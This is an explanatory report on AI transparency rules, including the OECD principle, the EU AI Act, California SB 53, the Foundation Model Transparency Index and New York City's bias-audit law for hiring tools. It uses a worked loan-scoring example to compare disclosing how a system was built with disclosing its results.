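### What the bank should tell the applicant

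Under the 2019 version, the bank should tell the applicant that a model scored the application and explain in general terms how such models work. Because the applicant was refused a loan, the bank should also give the factors and the logic in plain words. It could write that income raises the score, that debt and missed payments lower it, and that the total was too low for a loan. It does not have to say that each missed payment lowers the score by 10 points, because neither version requires that much detail. The applicant could use such a letter to check the facts but not to recalculate the score.

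If the formula counts as AI, the 2024 version calls for a better letter. Explaining three inputs is feasible and would be useful to the applicant, so the new condition doesn't excuse the bank. The bank should add what the model leaves out and normally say where it got the three figures. The average applicant, who scored 55 and got a loan, should be able to learn the same things about their own score.

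The 2024 version may give the applicant less if the bank uses a neural network. The 2019 clause called for the factors and the logic with no feasibility condition, though the words "consistent with the state of art" already gave a bank some room to provide less. Under the 2024 version, the bank can say that an explanation isn't feasible and send none.

The bank would still have to deal with the clause on challenges, to which the OECD did not attach the condition. It should provide information that enables the applicant to challenge the score, whether or not it can explain the model. A reluctant bank might send only the address of its complaints department, but this seems too little because the applicant would have nothing specific to complain about. The applicant would need at least the data that the model used, and probably a way to have the data corrected and the model rerun. On a strict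 reading, the clause is even stronger than in 2019, since the bank should provide whatever a challenge requires. The text allows both readings, and no court is likely to choose between them because the Recommendation isn't binding.

### Process or outcome transparency?

In both versions, the principle mainly calls for process transparency, mostly in the form of an account of how the decision procedure worked in a single case. It covers the development process in less detail. The OECD's rationale includes understanding how a system is developed and trained, but the clauses themselves mention only a general understanding of AI systems. Detailed development records come under traceability, and nothing in the Recommendation requires the bank to publish them.

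Neither version calls for outcome transparency, meaning the publication of results measured over many cases. A bank can follow Principle 1.3 without publishing how many loan applicants it refuses, whether it refuses some groups more often, or how many rejected applicants would have repaid. The words on capabilities and limitations come closest, but a bank could satisfy them with a sentence or two.

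In the 2019 text, "outcome" referred to the result that the applicant should be able to understand and challenge. The text did not call for the bank to publish its results. In 2024 the OECD also recommended that governments adopt "outcome-based approaches that provide flexibility in achieving governance objectives". A government could follow this advice by making banks report their error rates, or by setting a target for those rates and keeping the results confidential.

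### How national rules carry it out

In its 2024 report the OECD grouped national measures on transparency by what they require. Some rules require organisations to disclose that they use AI. Helsinki and Amsterdam keep public registers of the algorithms they use, and the United Kingdom has a standard for public bodies that report on their algorithmic tools. Other rules concern how a system works. Spain's "Rider Law" of 2021 made transparency mandatory for AI systems that influence working conditions or employment status. Others require explanations of individual decisions. Public bodies in Norway must give these explanations, which help people complain or appeal.

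The OECD also counts the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in this group because, in its view, Article 22 establishes a "right to explanation". That reading is generous, since Article 22 gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions and to have a human intervene but doesn't mention explanation. Like the 2024 clause on challenges, it lets people make a challenge without specifying what they must know to do so.

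Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compares AI rules around the world and calls them a "patchwork". It sorts the rules into watermarking, which marks the output itself; duties to disclose information unasked; and rights to request information. For a loan score, watermarking is irrelevant, but whether information comes unasked or on request may matter a great deal, since an applicant who doesn't know a model was involved is unlikely to ask about it.

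These rules match the principle, but that doesn't show that the principle caused them. The French law on government algorithms that the OECD cites dates from 2016, and the GDPR took effect in 2018, both before the OECD had adopted anything on AI. Digital Policy Alert's comparison also includes rules from China, which the OECD's report does not list as an adherent. The clearest sign of the Recommendation's influence is the definition of an AI system, which the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention took from the OECD.

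### OECD guidance since 2025

The OECD has since added guidance on what companies should report and do. Since 2025 it has run a voluntary reporting framework that grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 governments. Developers of advanced AI systems submit reports on how they manage risks, so that their measures are easier to compare. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) begins a series on the reports submitted under version 2.0 of the framework. The framework concerns transparency about the development process and the company's governance, which Principle 1.3 covers only briefly. The applicant would learn little from the reports, because they come from developers of advanced systems, don't cover a bank's scoring formula, and don't explain individual decisions.

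The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), published in February 2026, is closer to the bank's situation. It is meant to help multinational companies apply the AI principles together with the OECD's standards on responsible business conduct, and it is also voluntary. It covers developers, suppliers of data, computing power and money, and companies outside the technology sector that use AI, so it would include a multinational bank even if the bank had bought its model. One part deals with transparency, explainability and traceability together throughout a system's life, whereas the Recommendation puts traceability under accountability.

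The guidance has six steps. A company should build responsible conduct into its policies and management, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track its efforts and their results, communicate what it has done, and provide or help with a remedy where appropriate. The communication step concerns the company's actions, so a bank might report that it had tested its model for discrimination without publishing the results.

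The step on remedies goes beyond Principle 1.3, which goes no further than enabling people to challenge an outcome. The OECD thinks other AI risk frameworks cover remedies less fully. If the two missed payments on the applicant's file were errors, the bank would have to do more than accurately explain the wrong score. It should correct the file, rescore the application at 53, and offer the loan if the applicant still wants it.

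## Disclosing the process: what it shows and what it leaves out

The OECD principle calls for an account of how a decision came about, and guidance for practitioners gives more detail on what that account should contain. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for British public bodies from the Alan Turing Institute, sets out three things an organisation should be able to do. The first is to justify its process, which for the bank means showing that the people who designed and introduced the model paid attention to ethics, fairness and safety throughout. The second is to explain an outcome, such as the applicant's score of 33, in everyday language. The third is to justify that outcome, for instance by showing that it is fair to turn someone down for two missed payments. Leslie calls the first "process transparency" and groups the other two under "outcome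 transparency".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes nearly the same distinction in guidance it wrote with the Turing Institute. *What goes into an explanation?* calls evidence of good governance "process-based" and the reasoning behind a particular decision "outcome-based". An explanation of the data, for example, is process-based if it covers where the past loans came from and how the developer checked them, and outcome-based if it covers the applicant's own figures and their source.

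The scoring rule is harder to classify as process or outcome information. The ICO lists a model's "variables and rules" among outcome-based information, because they show how the inputs became an output. A bank that publishes its formula has then disclosed something about outcomes, even if it hasn't mentioned any applicant. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a teaching page, describes a different scheme, which Ostmann and Dorobantu devised in 2021. In their scheme, process information is everything about a system's design, development and deployment except its logic, so the formula falls into a separate category. But they also count source code as process information, and the formula could easily be a line of code.

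Critics of process disclosure distinguish instead between the steps that developers took and the results they achieved. The formula came out of those steps but doesn't show how well it works, so it fits neither category.

| What the bank discloses | Leslie and the ICO | Ostmann and Dorobantu | Steps or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer chose and checked the past loans | Process | Process | Steps |
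| The scoring rule | Outcome | System logic | Neither |
| Error rates in tests | Process, as part of the test records | Process | Results |
| The reasons for this refusal | Outcome | Part process, part system logic | Left out, since the distinction concerns whole systems |

The formula is part of the bank's decision procedure, so publishing it is process transparency in the broad sense, whatever the ICO calls it. The critics' complaint is mostly about the development process. An order to "disclose the process" could therefore mean different things, and a legislator would do better to name the documents to be disclosed.

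### What the record contains

Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence systems*, divide the life of a decision system into eight phases, each of which produces information that outsiders might want. For the loan model, the record could look like this:

| Phase | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
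| Requirements | What the model should predict, who could suffer from its mistakes, and whether a loan officer has the last word |
| Data collection | Which past loans the developer obtained, and from which lenders and years |
| Preparation of the training data | Which loans the developer dropped or corrected, and why |
| Choice of method | Why the developer chose a points formula over a neural network |
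| Training | What the program tried to get right, such as overall accuracy or similar error rates across groups |
| Testing | Which loans the developer tested the model on, and how well it did |
| Use | How the bank chose the cutoff of 50, and what officers do with scores close to it |
| Evaluation in use | How well the model works on the bank's own applicants |

A record like this can include information that is missing from the formula. The applicant who wonders why a missed payment takes off 10 points rather than 4 might learn that a program derived the number from past loans, or that a manager picked it. A regulator might notice that the training data covers only people who got a loan, since no lender knows whether the people it refused would have repaid. A low error rate among borrowers would not reveal that gap.

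If the bank bought its model, the developer has most of the record and the bank has the last two phases, so neither can produce all of it alone. To deal with scattered records, Leslie proposes a "process log", a single digital file combining governance records, monitoring results, and the data from modelling, training and testing. Before the project starts, the team should also decide who is responsible for each check, when it is due, and how to log it. Otherwise people tend to write the record from memory afterwards, when they already know which choices they will have to defend.

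An organisation can also show different parts of the log to different readers. A regulator could see the test files, while an applicant gets a page in plain language. Leslie wants the process to be as open to public scrutiny as possible, except where confidentiality is justified or the details would help people game the system.

Hauer and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge a system from documents alone, even with the source code included. A system that learns has two sets of code, the program that works out a model from past data and the finished model that scores new cases. The training program doesn't show what the model will look like, because that also depends on the data, the settings, and sometimes even the order in which the program read the data. The finished model doesn't show which measure of quality the developer was aiming for.

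They therefore distinguish transparency from "inspectability", which lets an outsider query the system. A tester could send the bank's model an invented applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and no missed payments, then repeat the test with one and two missed payments. The scores would be 53, 43 and 33, so each missed payment lowers the score by 10 points. A tester who knew that the rule was a simple sum could recover every number in it with four well-chosen applicants. A neural network would require far more tests, and the tester would still learn only how it behaves on the cases tried.

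### The technical file under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires such a record for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Before putting a system on the market, the developer must prepare technical documentation that covers the system's general logic and main design choices, where the training data came from and how the developer prepared it, and the arrangements for human oversight. The documentation must also include results, such as signed and dated test reports and the system's accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the bank will use it.

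The developer must keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities if they ask. A bank that buys the model receives instructions for use, which include the model's accuracy and known limitations, and the public can find a short entry in an EU database. The applicant, who has the most at stake in the decision, has no right to see the file and depends on a regulator to read it. This works only if the regulator has enough staff and a reason to open that particular file.

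These duties don't bind banks yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes it as giving businesses more time to comply. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, is 2 December 2027.

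### Amsterdam's register and the missing results

Public registers let anyone read part of the record. The Netherlands has a national register of the algorithms that public bodies use. In April 2024, one entry in Amsterdam's own register described a model that estimates which homes people may be letting illegally to tourists.

Under "Performance", the city explains that it uses a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. It says the method can approximate reality quite well but may fit its training data too closely, and that the developers studied how many layers the trees could have without this happening. The city does not say how often the model is right. Critics point out that the same description would fit a model that is 60 percent accurate, which would make 400 mistakes in 1,000 homes, and one that is 99 percent accurate, which would make 10.

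The rest of the entry has similar gaps. The city uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each fact contributed to a result, to help staff understand the model, but it doesn't report whether they understand it. (In experiments the critics cite, such explanations brought only marginal improvements.) The city also wrote instructions and runs training to keep employees from trusting the model too much, but doesn't report whether this works. It checks for discrimination with a toolkit that contains several measures of fairness, without saying which of them the model should meet.

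That last omission could matter a great deal in lending. Lydia Liu and colleagues simulated credit decisions in 2018 and found that a bank could approve two groups at equal rates and still widen the gap between them, because the poorer group got more loans that its members couldn't repay, and the defaults left them worse off. A bank that reported only that it had "checked the model for fairness" might have used equal approval rates as its measure.

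The critics argue that nobody can reliably predict how a machine learning model will behave from the steps that went into it. Competent people can follow sensible steps and still produce a model that doesn't work. During the covid pandemic, developers built hundreds of AI tools to detect the disease, and *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that none of them had helped. A reader who sees only a list of steps has to trust that the developers looked at the results and found them acceptable.

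The objection seems right about the Amsterdam entry, though the city deserves some credit for disclosing far more than most organisations do, and it could hardly publish the findings of a bias study it had planned for the pilot. The objection is weaker against process disclosure in general. Ostmann and Dorobantu divide process information into "procedural" information, such as how a developer ran its tests, and "substantive" information, which includes what the tests found. By that standard, Amsterdam's register falls short because it leaves out most of the substantive information, which the city could fix by adding a few numbers.

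### What people want from a procedure

A different reply to the critics is that people judge a procedure by more than its results. Researchers have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in courts and other settings without AI. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who reviewed the work in 2018, concluded that people are more satisfied with a result if they think the procedure was fair, even when the result goes against them. When people judge fairness, they care about having a chance to be heard ("voice") and about whether the decision-maker is willing to consider their needs ("benevolence"), and accuracy is not their main concern.

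If the two missed payments were recorded in error, the refused applicant would probably want to know whether anyone at the bank will look at the evidence. The applicant can learn this only from information about the decision procedure.

The evidence on algorithms is thinner. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining step by step how it worked didn't make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80 percent of the groups left it unchanged. Perhaps they valued being heard, but they may also have tried the alternatives and found none better. In a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman (2022), people thought a decision illegitimate if it rested on arbitrary or morally objectionable grounds, whether the result was good or bad. But each participant judged single decisions and might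 have assumed that bad reasons lead to more mistakes in the long run.

These findings support telling people how they can object, who will review the decision, and what it was based on. They give little support for publishing training records, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues is evidence against expecting much from publishing a rule alone. People can also feel fairly treated when they are not. For example, a bank's complaints department could listen courteously to everyone while the bank keeps using a poor model.

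### Reporting on values

The critics accept that procedures matter. In their view the usual ways of publishing results, such as model cards, concentrate on the accuracy and fairness of the algorithm and neglect the people around it. Their alternative, value-based transparency, has five parts. For the loan model, the bank would publish:

1. the values it considered, such as accurate lending, fairness and the chance to contest a refusal;
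2. what it means by each of them, for instance that fairness means wrongly refusing creditworthy people from different groups equally often;
3. a measurable requirement for each, such as a maximum gap between the groups, or a limit of ten days for correcting a file;
4. how well the system meets these requirements, and whether it continues to do so over time;
5. where the values conflict and what the bank chose, for example a lower cutoff that wrongly refuses fewer people but leads to more defaults.

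The fourth part supplies what the Amsterdam entry lacks. The measurements should cover the loan officers as well as the model, for example how many of the model's mistakes they correct and how many of its correct scores they override. Officers can undo the model's fairness or improve on it, so figures for the model alone may mislead. Because "voice" can be one of the values, the bank could also report how many refusals people contested and how many challenges succeeded.

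The proposal lets an outsider see which values are missing. If the bank's list doesn't mention privacy, a journalist can ask why. But the bank still picks the measures and sets the limits, unless a law does. It could set the permitted gap between groups to the gap the model already has, then report full success. To notice this, a reader would need some of the development record, such as the date the bank set the limit. "Benevolence" is even harder to measure. The critics expect it to become clear from the values the bank considered and how it resolved conflicts between them. This seems optimistic, because a bank with good advisers can write a list that looks considerate even if the bank isn't benevolent.

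### Harms that are rare or come late

Sometimes there are no results to publish. A new model has no history of use, and a borrower may default years after a bank approves the loan. The bank can test the model on old loans, but those borrowers faced different economic conditions.

Rare harms are even harder to measure. If a system causes a disaster once in a million uses, a tester who runs 100,000 independent trials has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none, the same result they would get from a system that never causes one. When the harm would be very large, it also makes little sense to wait until its rate can be measured. Tests of a system's capabilities will help, but the other evidence available beforehand is about process: what the developer looked for, what safeguards it has, and who can stop a release.

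California took this approach with developers of the most capable AI models in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025. The act concerns "catastrophic" risks, in which a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The bank's loan model falls far below both thresholds.

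The information goes to different readers:

- **The public** gets the developer's safety framework, which describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, what would count as a dangerous capability, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. With each new model it also gets a report that summarises the risk assessments and their results.
- **The state's Office of Emergency Services** gets confidential summaries of the risks from models that the developer uses internally, normally every three months. It also gets reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days of their discovery.
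- **An appropriate authority**, such as the police, must hear within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

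Unlike a public register, SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. Breaking its own rules is a violation, and so is making a materially false statement about them, unless the statement was made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Staff who assess these risks are legally protected if they report violations, which gives the state a way to learn that a developer isn't following its published process. However, the developer writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for danger, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a strict one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

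*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends California's SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may expose society to serious harm. The law is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. For that, the state has to be able to check what companies report, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

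New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the success of the state bills that became law to their being modest and mirroring what the industry already did. SB 53 still serves a purpose, since California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient.

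The European Union relies more on disclosure to a regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories fill in a form on matters such as the model's design, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to build it. They give the relevant parts to the EU's AI Office on request and to companies that build products on the model, but they only have to consider publishing the information. Developers of the riskiest models also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model.

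### How much AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Many concern process, such as where training data came from and what instructions the developer gave to the people who produced it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 across 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Five of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from a high one.

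The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It has fallen since then partly because the researchers revised their criteria in 2025 for the first time, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

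Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The code may not have caused the difference, since more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The scores predate SB 53's requirements, which began in January 2026, so they don't measure the law's effect.

A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, but the practices it disclosed could still be poor. The index is more useful for finding what outsiders can't check. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects. They were more willing to publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the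 answers were in a model's training data, a good result may reflect memory more than ability, and readers can't tell which without knowing what the data contained.

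## Disclosing outcomes: what it shows and what it leaves out

An organisation can publish how well a system works instead of describing how it came about. The bank would report, across many applicants, how often the model is wrong, whether it is wrong more often about some groups than others, and whether it gets worse over time. These figures are more useful to regulators and journalists, who judge the model as a whole, than to the refused applicant.

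A single accuracy figure isn't enough. If 95 of every 100 applicants would repay, a bank that approves everyone is right 95 percent of the time without assessing any of them. The bank therefore has to report wrong approvals, which lose it money, separately from wrong refusals, which deny loans to people who would have repaid. Its repayment records cover only people who got a loan, so to estimate how often it wrongly refuses someone, it would have to lend to a small random sample of those it would normally turn down, which is expensive.

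### Model cards and design publicity

In computer science the usual format for such figures is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and lists its intended use, the test data, the measures the developer chose, the results overall and for separate groups, and any ethical concerns and caveats. One of the original examples is a card for a model that detects toxic comments, with "toxic" defined as rude or disrespectful enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. Without that definition the error rate would mean very little. A card for the loan model would likewise have to define "failing to repay", which could mean one late instalment or a loan that the bank has written off.

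Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, ask for more than test results. They want the public to be able to judge whether the use of an algorithm is justified, and for this an organisation has to disclose four things. The bank would publish:

1. the goal of the model and the limits on it, such as profitable lending without discrimination;
2. how the developer translated this into something a program can measure, for instance that wrongly refusing someone counts as much as wrongly approving someone, and that fairness means equal error rates;
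3. how well the model does by these measures, and on what test data;
4. proof that the bank applies the same rule to everyone, with a notice whenever it changes the rule by retraining the model.

The second item is easy to overlook. Loi and colleagues give the example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose. The airline could count a customer as lost after a year without revenue, or only after a year with neither revenue nor flights, so that people flying on free promotional tickets still count as customers. The two definitions produce different models with different accuracy figures, which readers can't compare without knowing the definitions. So design publicity includes some information about the development process, mostly what readers need to understand the results.

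Loi and colleagues think explanations of single decisions can't do this because they assume the rule without justifying it. An applicant who learns that two missed payments lowered their score by 20 points still doesn't know whether it is reasonable to judge people by missed payments. A single case also doesn't reveal indirect discrimination. A model that uses postcodes may disadvantage an ethnic group even if ethnicity isn't one of its inputs, and the pattern appears only over many decisions.

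Loi and colleagues also make the bolder claim that if the goals are justifiable, the model achieves them well enough and the organisation applies it consistently, then every resulting decision is justified, even one based on a wrong prediction. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions. Any lender will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid, since nobody can know the future. A refused applicant might accept the system and still ask for an exception. Loi and colleagues compare granting one to a case in which a hospital allocates a scarce life-saving resource by lottery, but the person in charge recognises the head physician's son and skips the draw.

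This seems right for mistakes that come from not knowing the future. It is less convincing if the two missed payments are errors in the bank's files. In that case, the bank applied its rule consistently to false information, and it could have found the errors fairly easily. The applicant is asking the bank to apply the rule to the correct figures, not to make an exception. Good overall results don't make up for leaving the applicant no way to get this done.

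### Approval rates in two groups

Suppose 200 people in group A and 100 people in group B apply to the bank in one year. The bank approves 120 in group A and 45 in group B, so the approval rates are 60 and 45 percent. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which is 0.75 here.

US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long compared such ratios with a benchmark known as the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse or disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than another. The bank misses the benchmark, which would have required it to approve at least 48 people in group B. The rule comes from hiring, not lending, and even in hiring it is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment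 Opportunity Commission (EEOC), one of these agencies, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

The ratio shows that the bank approved the two groups at different rates. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if both groups had the same prospects, a gap this wide would appear only about once or twice in 100 such years. With only 40 applicants in one group and 20 in the other, however, a gap this wide would appear about a quarter of the time, so a small lender could miss the benchmark by chance.

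The ratio doesn't show that the bank treated anyone unfairly. Two very different banks could report the same 0.75:

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: would repay | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Group A: approved | The same 120 | The same 120 |
| Group B: would repay | 45 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Group B: approved | The same 45 | 45 of those 60 |
| Group B: would repay but refused | 0 | 15 |

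The first bank predicts perfectly. Its gap comes entirely from differences in people's finances, and those differences may have unjust causes, but the model isn't one of them. The second bank turns away a quarter of the creditworthy applicants in group B and none of those in group A. Neither bank can tell from its own records which situation it is in, because the records don't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

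A good ratio proves just as little. Either bank could reach 0.8 by picking three more people from group B at random. To approve both groups at equal rates, the first bank would have to lend to 60 people in group B, and 15 of them, a quarter, would default, compared with none in group A. As long as the groups differ in how many people would repay, a bank can't have both equal approval rates and equal error rates unless it lends by lottery. Somebody has to choose between the two measures, and a published ratio doesn't show who chose or why.

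The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method for finding differences between groups, not as a theory of discrimination. Under American law, employers can defend a test with a low ratio by showing that the test is job-related and necessary to the business. A low ratio is therefore a reason to ask how the test works, which is a question about process.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

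New York City requires employers to publish ratios like these under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers and employment agencies may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool in the city unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and provide the required notices.

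An independent auditor has to repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share it selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must tell candidates that a tool will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it looks at. Candidates may ask for an alternative, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

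The law sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer keep using a tool that scores 0.4 as long as the employer publishes the figure. The idea is that job seekers will avoid biased employers, and that employers will buy fairer tools because they fear embarrassment or a lawsuit.

The required figures measure the tool's output, not the outcome for the candidate. A recruiter may narrow or widen the gap between groups at the next stage, and the audit won't show it. The median is also an odd threshold for many jobs. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median and still have very different chances of an interview.

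To see how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in warehouses or shops.

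The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is hiding something. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere.

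The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the 0.8 benchmark. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would miss that benchmark, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios. Employers had a motive to withhold bad results, though this evidence doesn't prove that they did. The penalty for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination suit based on a published ratio could cost much more.

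Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This differs less from the earlier finding than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53 percent.

The quality of the audits varied widely. The law lets employers pool data from other users of the same tool, so a company may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. An auditor without enough real data may use test data, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores, which would not measure how the tool treats anyone.

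Missing information caused even more trouble. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. In the loan example, suppose that another 30 applicants, all from group B, left the question blank. If the bank refused all 30, the group's approval rate would be 45 out of 130, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.58. If it approved them all, the ratio would rise to 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the hiring audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that this case is extreme, and that the share would drop to 28 percent if the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex.

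### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's complaints hotline, and 75 percent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

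Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer in question. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts such bias audits. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

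Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

Much of what went wrong seems fixable. The city could decide which tools the law covers instead of leaving that to employers, and it could keep all the audits in one public place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. A shared archive would also stop employers from replacing last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. But even a well-enforced law would depend on process information, because readers can't interpret a ratio unless they know whose data went into it, how much was missing, and what the employer does with the score.

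### The case for judging systems by their results

Some writers still think regulators should care mainly about results. Alex John London argued for this in 2019 using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They were right to use both because the drugs work. Plausible theories have often misled doctors, who can keep using a treatment that doesn't work because they have a convincing account of why it should. London therefore prefers careful evidence that a system is accurate for a specific use to a requirement that people be able to interpret it.

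This argument is strong for a program that reads scans. Doctors can often find out later whether a patient had the disease, even if the program cleared them. A lender can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it lacks half of the evidence that London's argument relies on. Doctors and patients also mostly want the same thing, whereas a bank may make a good profit from a model that wrongly refuses many people, as long as the people it accepts repay.

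The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the usual demand for "explicable" AI is misdirected, because a decision needs an explanation when its consequences are serious, whether a person or a machine made it. Many uses of machine learning, in his view, are too trivial to need one. For serious decisions, he argues that people can judge whether an explanation is acceptable only if they already know which considerations should count. But then they could write those considerations into an ordinary program, and they would lose the benefit of machine learning, which is that it finds patterns nobody specified.

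Robbins's argument gives less support to opaque lending models than it first appears. If a refused loan calls for reasons, the bank should not use a model that can't supply them, however low its error rates. The catch also seems overstated, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A loan officer who couldn't write down a formula for creditworthiness would still know that an applicant's first name shouldn't count.

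In a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Joshua New and Daniel Castro (2018) applied the preference for results to regulation, calling for "algorithmic accountability" in place of transparency requirements. They argue that the operator, their term for whoever deploys a system, should be able to check that it works as intended and to find and correct harmful results. The operator, rather than the developer, should be primarily liable if the system causes significant harm.

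The Niskanen Center, another think tank, welcomed the report and suggested adjusting the rules to the decision. Unimportant decisions would need no new rules. Important decisions might call for some explanation if the algorithm was simple, and for error analysis, confidence measures or proof that the operator followed a regular procedure if it was complex. Applied strictly, this would give a loan applicant reasons from a bank that uses the three-part formula but only statistics from a bank that uses a neural network. Oddly, the applicant would lose the reasons because the bank had picked a model that was harder to follow.

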